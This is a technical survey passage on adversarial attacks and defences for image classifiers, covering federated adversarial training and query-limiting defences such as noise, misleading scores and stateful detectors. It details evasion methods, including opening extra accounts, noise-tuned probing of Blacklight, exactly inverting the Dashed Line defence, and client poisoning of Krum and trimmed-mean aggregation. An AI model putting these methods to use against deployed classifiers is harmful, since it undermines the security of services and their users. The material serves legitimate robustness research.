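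They also searched for settings that help against both attackers, this time also varying the momentum, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). The tuned models resisted transfer attacks much better than the default models did, and query attacks slightly better. Adversarial training beat tuning by a wide margin on both measures and lowered ordinary accuracy by only one point, though they describe the tuned settings as a strong compromise by comparison. The argument for tuning is that it takes less compute. The tuned models needed 41 passes through the data on average, compared with 186 at the default settings, while adversarial training can take 40 GPU hours per model.

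The 48% in the first row is especially likely to fall under a better surrogate attack. On the same network, 500 queries left only 13% of predictions unchanged, so adversarial examples within the budget exist for at least 87% of the images. The surrogate attack missed many of them. All ten surrogates used the default training settings, and an attacker who knew about the low learning rate could choose different settings.

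## Adversarial training across federated clients

A dishonest client in federated averaging has the model's parameters, so the honest clients need a defence that works against a white-box attacker. Adversarial training is the main candidate, but no party in a federation can run it alone, because the server has no data and each client has only its own.

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, had the clients run it separately. Their method is ordinary federated averaging with an attack added to each client's training:

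1. The server sends the current parameters to the clients.
2. In each batch of its data, a client replaces some examples (half, in the basic version) with adversarial ones. It makes these by running PGD on its own copy of the model.
3. The client updates its copy on the mixed batch and moves on to the next.
4. The client uploads its parameters, and the server averages them.

In favourable conditions this works almost as well as central training. Zizzo and colleagues gave 51 clients equal shares of the data and let all of them take part in every round. Budgets are in the $L_\infty$ norm:

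| Dataset | Budget | Central: ordinary accuracy | Central: under PGD | Federated: ordinary accuracy | Federated: under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.2% | 92.8% | 99.1% | 90.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 89.3% | 80.4% | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 38.6% | 70.3% | 35.6% |

Zizzo and colleagues then tried a more realistic dataset, in which each of 3,500 clients holds one person's handwriting and only three clients train per round. The basic method failed to converge, but training worked when clients made 10% of their examples adversarial for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. Compared with central training, robust accuracy was then 33.7% rather than 37.2%, and ordinary accuracy was ten points lower. A longer attack with 40 restarts lowered the robust accuracy of every model on this dataset by another 10 to 20%. They found the training schedule by trial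 and error, which is difficult in a real federation because nobody has all the data to test on.

### Why the clients' models drift apart

Training on local data makes the clients' models diverge. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) lists skewed labels and small local datasets among the main causes.

Adversarial training adds to this drift, because each client attacks its own model. If a client has mostly cat pictures, its model soon leans towards "cat", and PGD finds changes to the pictures that fool that model. These are quite different from the changes that a client with mostly dog pictures trains on. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, found that the clients' parameters moved further apart as the training attack got stronger.

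Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, tested federated adversarial training with five clients. On CIFAR-10, it matched central training at 42% robust accuracy when the data was evenly mixed, but reached 36% when the labels were skewed. On a set of handwritten letters and digits, skew lowered robust accuracy from 72% to 58%. Adversarial training on skewed CIFAR-10 data took about 800 rounds to converge, compared with 300 for ordinary federated training.

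Models need more passes through the data to fit adversarial examples than ordinary ones, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*. Clients could make more passes per round to try to speed up training, but every extra pass between two rounds of averaging gives their models more time to drift apart.

### Changing how long clients train

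Shah and colleagues found that the harm from long local training shows up late. With 5 or 20 passes per round, robust accuracy rose quickly to nearly the level that one pass per round reached after 800 rounds, and then fell. Their method, FedDynAT, therefore starts with many passes and reduces the number. In round $t$ each client makes

$$E_t = E_0 \, \gamma^{\lfloor t/F \rfloor}$$

passes, rounded to a whole number. One schedule they tried starts at 50 passes and halves the number every five rounds, so it reaches a single pass by round 30. FedDynAT also penalises a client for changing the parameters that matter most to the other clients' models.

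On skewed CIFAR-10 data, FedDynAT reached 35.9% robust accuracy in 100 rounds, while training with one pass per round took 800 rounds to reach 36%. Most of the benefit seems to come from FedDynAT's schedule for the number of passes. After 50 rounds, robust accuracy was 27.8% with a fixed number of passes, 34.8% with the schedule alone, and 35.3% with both the schedule and the penalty. The 27.8% figure is probably too low for a fair comparison, because Shah and colleagues chose the fixed number of passes that gave the best ordinary accuracy. By 100 rounds, the fixed version was less than one percentage point behind FedDynAT.

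The total work for each client doesn't have to increase. The schedule that starts at 50 adds up to about 560 passes over 100 rounds, fewer than the 800 passes in a schedule of 800 single-pass rounds. But the experiments had at most ten clients, all training in every round, which resembles a group of hospitals. A phone that joins only one early round would have to do 50 passes of adversarial training in that round.

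### Correcting for skewed labels

Another approach is to stop the clients' models from learning their own label frequencies. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, change the loss that each client trains on:

$$\ell(x', y) = -\log \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(f(x') + \log \pi\right)$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's vector of scores for the adversarial example $x'$, and $\pi$ lists the share of each class in the client's data. The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and the subscript picks out the correct class.

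Suppose one client's pictures are 90% cats and 10% dogs, and another client's are the reverse. For a picture too blurred to identify, training with the ordinary loss makes the first model score "cat" higher than "dog" by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and the second model score "dog" higher by the same amount. With the new loss, the term $\log \pi$ already supplies this difference, so both models learn to score the two classes equally, and the server can average them with less damage. This again assumes that clients differ only in their mix of labels.

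On heavily skewed CIFAR-10 data, CalFAT raised ordinary accuracy by 18 points over the basic method. Robust accuracy rose from 26.7% to 31.1% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 22.5% to 22.9% under AutoAttack. CalFAT therefore mainly recovers ordinary accuracy, which can still be essential. On SVHN, the basic method scored about 19.5% both with and without PGD, which suggests that it gave almost every image the same label. CalFAT reached 84% on ordinary images and 33% under AutoAttack.

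### Weighting clients and examples

The server can also reduce the effect of drift when it averages the clients' parameters. In Zhu and colleagues' method, SFAT, each client reports its loss on its adversarial examples along with its parameters. The server scales each loss by the size of the client's dataset, then gives extra weight to the clients with the lowest scaled losses. The adjustment is mild. With five clients that have equal amounts of data and a typical setting, the favoured client gets 23% of the weight and the others get 19% each.

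Zhu and colleagues found that favouring clients with high adversarial loss gave worse results than no reweighting, even though these are the clients that the model serves badly. Their explanation is that a high adversarial loss indicates a strongly biased local model. When low-loss clients were favoured, the favoured client changed from round to round. However, the server relies on the losses that clients report, so a malicious client could gain influence by falsely reporting a low one.

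Zhang and colleagues weight individual examples. Their method, DBFAT, counts how many PGD steps $d_i$ it takes to make the model misclassify example $i$, and gives the example a weight of

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

where the sum covers the batch. Examples near the decision boundary need few steps, so they count for more. A second term in the loss keeps the local model's prediction on the adversarial example close to the shared model's prediction on the original.

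Removing the weights lowered average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.9 points, and removing the second term lowered it by 1.0. The first result is puzzling because the formula gives nearly equal weights to the examples in a batch of normal size. In a batch of 64 whose examples take between 1 and 10 steps, with an average of 5, every weight lies between 0.97 and 1.

The table shows these methods' results on CIFAR-10 with skewed labels. It compares DBFAT with AVMixup, which trains on blends of ordinary and adversarial images and was the best alternative Zhang and colleagues tested.

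| Method | Compared with | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDynAT, 50 rounds | fixed number of passes | 67.1% → 66.6% | 27.8% → 35.3% | PGD |
| CalFAT | basic method | 47.0% → 64.7% | 22.5% → 22.9% | AutoAttack |
| SFAT | basic method | 58.1% → 63.4% | 29.2% → 31.7% | AutoAttack |
| DBFAT | AVMixup | 48.2% → 52.2% | 19.4% → 21.2% | AutoAttack |

Figures are comparable only within a row, because the papers skew the data differently and use different networks and numbers of clients. The basic method's ordinary accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 data ranges from 15% to about 70% across these four papers, and Zhang and colleagues report both 15% and 47% in different comparisons. Under AutoAttack, none of the three methods gained more than 2.5 points.

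### Clients that cannot afford the attack

Ten-step adversarial training needs eleven gradients for every update, which may be too much for a phone or a medical sensor. *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-computer interfaces, instead uses FGSM, which needs only two gradients per update but makes gradient masking more likely. *FedProphet* (2024) aims to reduce the memory that adversarial training needs.

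Clients with more computing power can also do adversarial training on behalf of the others. *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance. Adversarial images produce different means and variances from ordinary ones, so the method keeps a separate set for each. A client that trains only on ordinary images gets the adversarial set from clients that train on adversarial images.

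Chen and colleagues included this method in their CIFAR-10 comparison, where it scored 21.3% under AutoAttack, about one percentage point below basic federated adversarial training. The method is meant to help clients that can't run the attack themselves, which the comparison didn't test.

### Personalised models with adversarial training

All of these methods produce one shared model, so an insider still has an exact copy of every victim's model. Kim and colleagues developed pFedDef, which combines adversarial training with FedEM, the personalised method in which each client mixes three shared components using its own weights $\pi_{c,m}$.

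pFedDef aims to make a share $G$ of all training examples adversarial. Client $c$ can afford a share of at most $R_c$, so some clients fall short and others have to make more. The method chooses each client's actual share $F_c$ to minimise

$$\sum_m \left| \sum_c (F_c - G) \, n_c \, \pi_{c,m} \right| \quad \text{such that} \quad F_c \le R_c$$

where $n_c$ is the client's number of examples. (The formula in the paper has a misplaced index, and this version follows the explanation given with it.) The inner sum is the surplus or shortfall of adversarial examples for component $m$. The algorithm has three steps:

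1. Give every client a share of $G$, or $R_c$ if it can't afford $G$.
2. Pick a random client with capacity to spare and raise its share in small steps, until the total stops falling or the client reaches its limit.
3. Repeat with other clients.

For instance, three clients might have 1,000 examples each, with two components and $G = 0.5$. Client 1 can't make any adversarial examples, and its data belong 90% to component A and 10% to B, so it leaves a shortfall of 450 examples for A and 50 for B. Client 2 has no limit and a similar mix, 80% A and 20% B. Raising its share from 0.5 to 1 adds 400 examples for A and 100 for B, which cuts the total imbalance from 500 to 100. Client 3 has 10% A and 90% B, so raising its share now would increase the surplus for B. The extra work therefore goes to the client whose data most resemble the weak client's.

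Each client then makes its adversarial examples on its current model and replaces them every few rounds. Kim and colleagues tested the method with $G = 0.5$ and the same $L_2$ budget of 4.5 that they had used on undefended models:

| Dataset | Training, all adversarial | No attack | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | shared | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |
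| CIFAR-10 | local | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| CelebA | shared | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| CelebA | pFedDef | 78% | 35% | 61% |
| CelebA | local | 58% | 35% | 37% |
| Fake News | shared | 61% | 0% | 61% |
| Fake News | pFedDef | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| Fake News | local | 79% | 48% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | shared | 37% | 7% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | pFedDef | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | local | 26% | 7% | 9% |

pFedDef resists insiders better than the shared model on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 this costs 14 points of ordinary accuracy, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If insiders alter a share $a$ of all inputs, accuracy is $0.93(1-a)$ for the undefended shared model, $0.80 - 0.50a$ with adversarial training and $0.66 - 0.18a$ with pFedDef. The undefended model is the most accurate until insiders alter about 30% of inputs, and pFedDef becomes the best choice only above 44%. The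 case for pFedDef is much stronger on CelebA, where it costs no ordinary accuracy compared with the shared adversarially trained model, and on Fake News, where it gains 18 points.

The external results probably overstate how well adversarial training protects against outsiders. The outsider's surrogate was a separate model trained by federated averaging, and Kim and colleagues give no indication that it was adversarially trained. The transfer experiments on ImageNet showed that undefended surrogates are poor at fooling defended models. An outsider who trained a defended surrogate would probably lower the 77% on CIFAR-10, so part of the gap between 77% and 30% comes from the choice of surrogate. This doesn't affect the internal results, because the insiders attacked with their own defended models.

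The internal results have a different weakness because the insider attacks only its own mixture, as in the tests on undefended models, even though it holds all three components. Combining the changes of up to three insiders helped against FedEM but not against pFedDef. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients to attack random defences, but Kim and colleagues did not try averaging the gradient over many possible sets of weights. The 48% is therefore an upper bound.

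Drift, which badly damages a shared model, is useful here. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the average distance between clients' decision boundaries along adversarial directions from 4.5 for FedEM to 32.7 for pFedDef. A simpler way to get a similar effect is to train a shared model adversarially and then let each client continue training it on its own data. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this raised resistance to insider attacks close to pFedDef's level without training three components. The models eventually overfitted, just as undefended models did.

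### Filtering the input

Xiong and colleagues add a filter in front of each client's model. Singular value decomposition writes an image as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The filter multiplies these strengths by a mask $M$:

$$x = U \Sigma V^T \quad \longrightarrow \quad U (\Sigma \odot M) V^T$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, $U$ and $V$ describe the patterns, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The client learns the mask together with the model, half on ordinary and half on adversarial images, so that it can weaken the patterns that attacks exploit.

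The table shows the defence's gain, in percentage points, over basic federated adversarial training. Each range covers four transfer attacks at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Dataset and network | Mixed data: under attack | Mixed data: no attack | Skewed data: under attack | Skewed data: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 1.2 to 1.9 | −0.9 | 4.6 to 5.1 | −2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN28 | 2.0 to 4.3 | 0.4 | 8.4 to 9.3 | 3.0 |
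| SVHN, VGG11 | 2.5 to 7.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 to 3.4 | 0.5 |
| SVHN, WRN28 | 1.6 to 3.5 | −0.2 | 1.4 to 3.1 | 1.3 |

The gains are consistent but much smaller than the accuracy lost to skewed data. With the defence, VGG11 kept 80 to 85% accuracy under attack on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data but only 50 to 54% on skewed data.

These figures are weak evidence of robustness against a white-box attacker. An accuracy of 85% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would be about ten points above the best result under AutoAttack, and a small federated network is very unlikely to reach 85%. Attackers have also often broken preprocessing steps like this filter by computing gradients through them. An insider knows the design and has its own mask, so it could try this even without the victim's mask.

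### Poisoning the robust training

A client who plans to evade the model later can first sabotage the adversarial training. Servers can defend against malicious uploads by replacing the plain average with a more cautious rule. Zizzo and colleagues tested three such rules with 51 clients:

- **Krum** scores each upload by its squared distance to its nearest neighbours, and uses only the upload with the lowest score.
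- **Trimmed mean** looks at each parameter separately and averages only the values closest to the median.
- **Bulyan** uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of uploads, then applies a trimmed mean to them.

To attack the trimmed mean and Bulyan, all 24 malicious clients sent the same value for each parameter, 1.5 standard deviations below the honest mean (one for Bulyan). This value doesn't look suspicious because it is within the normal spread of uploads. About two of the 27 honest values will normally be lower still, so the median of all 51 falls at or next to the attackers' value. The trimmed mean then keeps only the three values nearest to the median, most of which will be the attackers'.

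The attack on Krum was more ambitious, because Krum uses a single accepted upload as the whole model. The attackers divided their model's scores by 100 during training, which encourages the scores to grow very large, and removed the division when they uploaded the model. The large scores mask the gradients of the cross-entropy loss, so the model appears robust to PGD. To stay close enough to the honest uploads, the attackers changed only the layer with the fewest weights.

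The table gives robust accuracy. For Krum under attack, it comes from a version of PGD that scales the scores back down first.

| Server's rule | Malicious clients in the attack | MNIST: no attack | MNIST: attacked | Fashion-MNIST: no attack | Fashion-MNIST: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | not tested | 90.9% | not tested | 69.4% | not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 92.8% | 46.2% | 69.1% | 50.5% |
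| Bulyan | 12 | 92.7% | 79.0% | 70.0% | 60.1% |
| Krum | 24 | 81.8% | 0.3% | 70.0% | 4.2% |

Testing with ordinary PGD alone would have missed the sabotage of Krum, because the poisoned MNIST model had 82.0% robust accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the unpoisoned one. AutoAttack should detect the sabotage, because one of its losses doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores.

Bulyan did best, but it faced half as many attackers, the most it can tolerate with 51 clients. The trimmed mean's 46.2% on MNIST is a peak that the model quickly lost as training continued. Ordinary accuracy was still 94% at that point, so a server that checked only that could easily have missed the problem.

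Without attackers, the trimmed mean and Bulyan barely reduced adversarial robustness in these tests. But *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (2022) cites a study by Lee that found such rules reduce it substantially. Zizzo and colleagues could test them only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two easy datasets, so their result may not carry over to harder ones.

Adversarial training may itself give some protection against cruder poisoning. Kim and colleagues found that when 10 of 40 clients scrambled their training labels, pFedDef and the shared adversarially trained model both lost less accuracy than their undefended counterparts. But pFedDef has no averaging rule that limits the effect of malicious updates, and they warn that existing rules of this kind may not suit a system that averages several components. A malicious client could therefore still damage all three components by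 uploading very large random values.

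## Limiting what queries reveal

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool. A company can also make the model's weaknesses harder to find, without fixing them, by limiting what its answers reveal and who receives them.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

A score-based attack compares the scores of nearly identical images. If a trial change lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.001 and the service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, the attacker sees a difference only about one time in ten, when the two values fall on either side of a rounding point. Larger trial changes show up more often but give a less precise estimate of the slope. If the rounding hides even those, the attacker can ignore the scores and run a label-only attack. Hiding scores therefore can't force an attacker to use more queries than the best label-only attack needs.

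That ceiling is often low. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, ran attacks on undefended networks. To make a CIFAR-10 model predict a chosen wrong class, NES took 707 queries on average with scores and HopSkipJump took 1,246 with labels. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump took slightly fewer queries than NES, 13,237 compared with 14,324. The comparison is rough because the two attacks had perturbation budgets in different norms and NES is not the best score-based attack. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, measured a median of 3,066 ImageNet queries for ECO, a better score-based attack, and 12,625 for HopSkipJump. Suya and colleagues found an even wider gap.

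Hiding the scores may therefore multiply the attacker's bill by four or more, but the bill is still small. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that commercial services typically charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. At that price, 12,625 queries cost less than $20. Hiding the scores also takes them away from honest customers.

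### Random noise

The service can add random noise to each input before classifying it, or to the values inside the network. The attacker's reply is to repeat queries and average the answers. Suppose a candidate change truly lowers the loss by $\Delta$, and the noise gives each answer a standard deviation of $s$. If the attacker sends the old and the new image $k$ times each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2/k}$. For the true difference to be twice that size, the attacker needs

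$$k = \frac{8s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $s = 0.02$, $k$ is 32. An attacker would identify the better image 64% of the time with one query per image and 98% of the time with 32, so a reliable comparison takes 64 queries instead of two. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of queries needed, but also cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Reusing the same noise for repeated images doesn't prevent averaging, because the attacker can alter one pixel slightly to get new noise. Attacks like NES need less certainty per step, since they average over many directions.

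*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) measured how much input noise helps against Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a WideResNet classified correctly. The attack had an $L_\infty$ budget of about 13/255 and 2,500 queries per image. It reduced accuracy to 1.6% on the undefended network and 53.3% on the noisy one. The noise alone caused mistakes on 4.2% of the unaltered pictures. None of the attacks in the comparison averaged the results of repeated queries, so 53.3% probably overstates how well the defence works.

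Randomising a model's hidden features may protect it better than randomising its inputs. Djilani and colleagues cite a study that found this, with little loss of accuracy. They also cite a study in which preprocessing made query attacks seven times less effective when the attacker did not know about it. Attacks designed for the preprocessor overcame it easily.

### Misleading scores

A 2022 defence called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) changes the scores but never the predicted label. The attacker watches the margin $L$, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and tries to push it below zero. AAA divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the direction within each:

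$$L_{\text{shown}} = 2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - L$$

With $\tau = 6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker who lowers the true margin therefore sees the reported margin rise and discards the change.

An attacker can respond by searching in the opposite direction. Fu and colleagues modified Square Attack to switch direction whenever 23 candidates in a row brought no improvement, which cut AAA's accuracy under attack from 73.4% to 22.2%. A later version of AAA makes the shown margin follow a wave, rising in some places and falling in others. Its accuracy under attack fell from 52.4% to 36.8%.

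Their own Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, jumps between two lines. If $b$ is the start of the interval and $u = L - b$ is the position within it, the shown margin is one of

$$b + h\tau + (1-h)u \qquad \text{or} \qquad b + h\tau - hu$$

The defence alternates between the upper and the lower line in narrow strips. With their settings, $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, each strip is 0.12 wide. An attacker who makes steady progress sees this:

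| True margin | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown margin | 4.67 | 0.60 | 4.53 | 0.66 | 4.39 |

The step from 4.1 to 4.0 looks like a huge improvement, so the attacker accepts it. Every further step within the interval looks worse. Switching direction helps only briefly, because it leads to the upper line, where the shown and true margins rise together.

The next table gives the WideResNet's accuracy under three versions of Square Attack. The last version sometimes accepts a candidate that looks worse, but less often as time passes.

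| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Input noise | AAA, original | AAA, wave | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept worse | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The 60.9% accuracy that Fu and colleagues treat as their defence's worst case comes from a weak attack, so it is little evidence of how the defence would perform against a capable attacker. The same tactic leaves even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, while the standard attack leaves it with 1.6%.

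The attacker has a much better reply, because the two lines never overlap. In the lowest interval, a shown margin above $h\tau = 1.8$ must come from the upper line and one below 1.8 from the lower. A shown margin of 0.60 therefore means a true margin of $(1.8 - 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0$, and a shown margin of 4.53 means $(4.53 - 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9$. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can undo the defence exactly, without extra queries, and run the standard attack. None of the tactics in the paper uses this method. If the company keeps the two constants secret, an attacker could probably estimate them by gradually blending one picture into another and watching how the shown margin jumps.

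Fu and colleagues decided against choosing the line at random because an attacker could repeat a query until both values appeared. If the two values are equally likely, this takes three queries on average, although they give five. They acknowledge that their defence does not protect against label-only attacks.

### Recognising near-copies

Query attacks send long runs of similar images, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that compares each query with earlier ones from the same account and bans the account if the queries are too similar. Feng and colleagues evaded this detector by opening more accounts, an average of two per image for Square Attack and 21 for HopSkipJump.

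Blacklight keeps one record for all accounts and rejects suspicious queries instead of banning anyone. For each image, it does the following:

1. It rounds the pixel values to steps of 50, so that tiny changes mostly disappear.
2. It slides a window of 20 values (50 for ImageNet) along the image and turns the contents into a hash, a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. A secret random number goes into each hash, so attackers can't compute the codes themselves.
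3. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It rejects the image if more than 25 of them match any one stored fingerprint.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested the Blacklight defense against five attacks. It usually detected an attack within two to seven queries, although the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

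Feng and colleagues then used the rejections to tune the attack. Their attacker adds random noise to an image, measures what share of the queries the service rejects, and uses binary search to find the smallest amount of noise that the service mostly accepts. The attack then makes trial changes of that size and redraws any that the service rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in use. The six attacks they adapted this way succeeded against Blacklight on 81 to 99% of CIFAR-10 images and 38 to 100% of ImageNet images. NES needed about 1,540 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with about 900 on an undefended model. The extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18 per image.

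The simple repairs tested did not work. A more sensitive setting raised Blacklight's false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9%, which for a service with a million queries a day means 9,000 legitimate queries wrongly rejected instead of 2,000. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Square Attack beat a combination of two detectors 95% of the time. Answering suspicious queries with random labels would hide the rejections, but someone who sent the same photograph twice could then get a wrong label without altering it.

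In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) found a method that needs far less probing. The attacker picks one random value in each window and raises or lowers it by 50, which changes nearly every hash. These perturbations are large in the $L_\infty$ norm but modest in $L_2$, because they affect only one value in 20 or 50.

### Following the whole sequence

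Newer detectors look at how queries relate to one another over time. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, use the angle between successive changes. Suppose an attacker sends $x + u_1$, $x + u_2$ and $x + u_3$, where the $u_i$ are independent random changes of equal length. In a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the two successive changes is

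$$\frac{(u_2 - u_1) \cdot (u_3 - u_2)}{\|u_2 - u_1\| \, \|u_3 - u_2\|} \approx \frac{-\|u\|^2}{2\|u\|^2} = -0.5$$

HopSkipJump produces many cosines near −0.5, and NES, which tries each direction both ways, produces −0.71. Ordinary photographs give widely scattered cosines. A small neural network that takes the last 256 cosines as input detected between 99.4% and 100% of attack sequences. The method depends on the order of the queries, so an attacker might try to evade it by sending unrelated pictures in between. Park and colleagues report that the method withstood two adaptive attacks better than earlier detectors.

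Li, Zhang and colleagues detect attacks by linking each query to the most similar earlier one. Attack queries grow into a large tree, while ordinary ones form small, scattered groups. Feng and colleagues' attacks can keep each pair of images just different enough to pass, but the tree still grows. In tests on four datasets, these attacks succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 4.08% against Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, which also caught most queries when four attacks ran at once.

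A tree takes about 20 queries to form, and a very quick attack can finish before then. Square Attack still succeeded on 20% of CIFAR-10 images, sometimes within ten queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested only existing adaptive attacks, and Blacklight had looked just as strong until someone designed an attack for it.

The newer methods improve most clearly on false alarms. When Li, Zhang and colleagues submitted the frames of ordinary videos, Blacklight flagged 31.68% of them and their method flagged 0.23%. Lee and colleagues address the same problem using the model's scores. During an attack, the original class's score drifts as the attacker makes progress, whereas they expect scores for surveillance stills to vary without a trend. Their detector collects at least 15 similar queries and raises an alarm only if a statistical test finds that successive scores depend on one another. It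 flagged all 100 attack sequences on each of two datasets and none of the sequences of surveillance stills, whereas Blacklight flagged nearly all of the surveillance sequences.

Their evidence on adaptive attacks is weaker. They report that two of Feng and colleagues' attacks never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues had measured success rates of 82% and 98%, so the newer versions of the attacks may have been poor. They also didn't test an attack on the score test itself, such as one that shuffles queries whose order doesn't matter.

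Detection can also hinder some model copying. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that in Papernot and colleagues' method of training a surrogate, the attacker sends slightly altered versions of earlier images. An attacker who only requests labels for unrelated photographs does not produce these near-duplicate queries.

### Rate limits and patience

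A rate limit caps the number of queries per account. With a cap of 100 a day, an attack that takes 1,540 queries needs 16 days with one account, or 16 accounts to finish in a day. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open accounts. Li, Shan and colleagues assume that attackers control many accounts and internet addresses, which is realistic for a free service but less so for one that checks identities.

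A record shared between accounts prevents that, but the company can't store it forever, so an attacker can stop at the first rejection and resume after the next reset. If Blacklight resets once a day, the fastest attack that Li, Shan and colleagues tried would take about three years per CIFAR-10 image. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate 333 days for their own method, by dividing an average of 6,721 queries per attack by about 20 undetected queries a day. Some attacks in that average are much faster. Square Attack needed only 346 queries on ImageNet when any wrong class would do, which would take less than three weeks at 20 queries a day. The attacker can also work on many images at the same time.

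### Several models instead of one

A company can run several models and average their scores. To an attacker who sends queries, the ensemble behaves like a single model, possibly a more robust one. If the service instead picks one of its models at random for each query, the answers become noisy, but the attacker can still average repeated answers to reduce the noise. The final input has to fool whichever model the service picks. If the attacker can retry, an input that fools three out of five models succeeds after 1.7 attempts on average.

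Replacing the model regularly makes old adversarial examples and stolen copies less useful, but it hardly affects an attack that finishes within the hour.

Giving each user a different copy of the model helps when the attacker's final input goes to other people, as with spam or malware. Paul Graham's 2002 argument for personal spam filters relied on this. Separate copies don't help if the attacker submits the input from their own account, because the copy that classifies it is the one they have been probing.

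The copies also have to differ greatly, since attacks transferred well even between Kim and colleagues' undefended personalised models. An attacker with several accounts can average over several copies, which favours attacks that exploit the weaknesses they share.

### Attackers who don't need the answers

If an attacker makes an adversarial example on a surrogate model and sends it once, a detector has no other queries to compare it with. Rounded or misleading scores don't help either, since the attacker only wants the wrong label. Li, Shan and colleagues leave these attacks to other defences, chiefly adversarial training. Random noise may spoil an example that barely crosses the decision boundary, and giving each user a different copy of the model helps only if the copies also differ from the surrogate.

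Li, Shan and colleagues also exclude attackers who hold the model's parameters, as clients in federated averaging do. They simulated attackers with perfect gradients, but these attackers still submitted every intermediate image to the service. Blacklight detected all the attacks based on Carlini and Wagner's method, which took about six queries each, and 81% of those based on PGD, which took about three. A federated client can run the whole attack on its own machine and submit only the final image.
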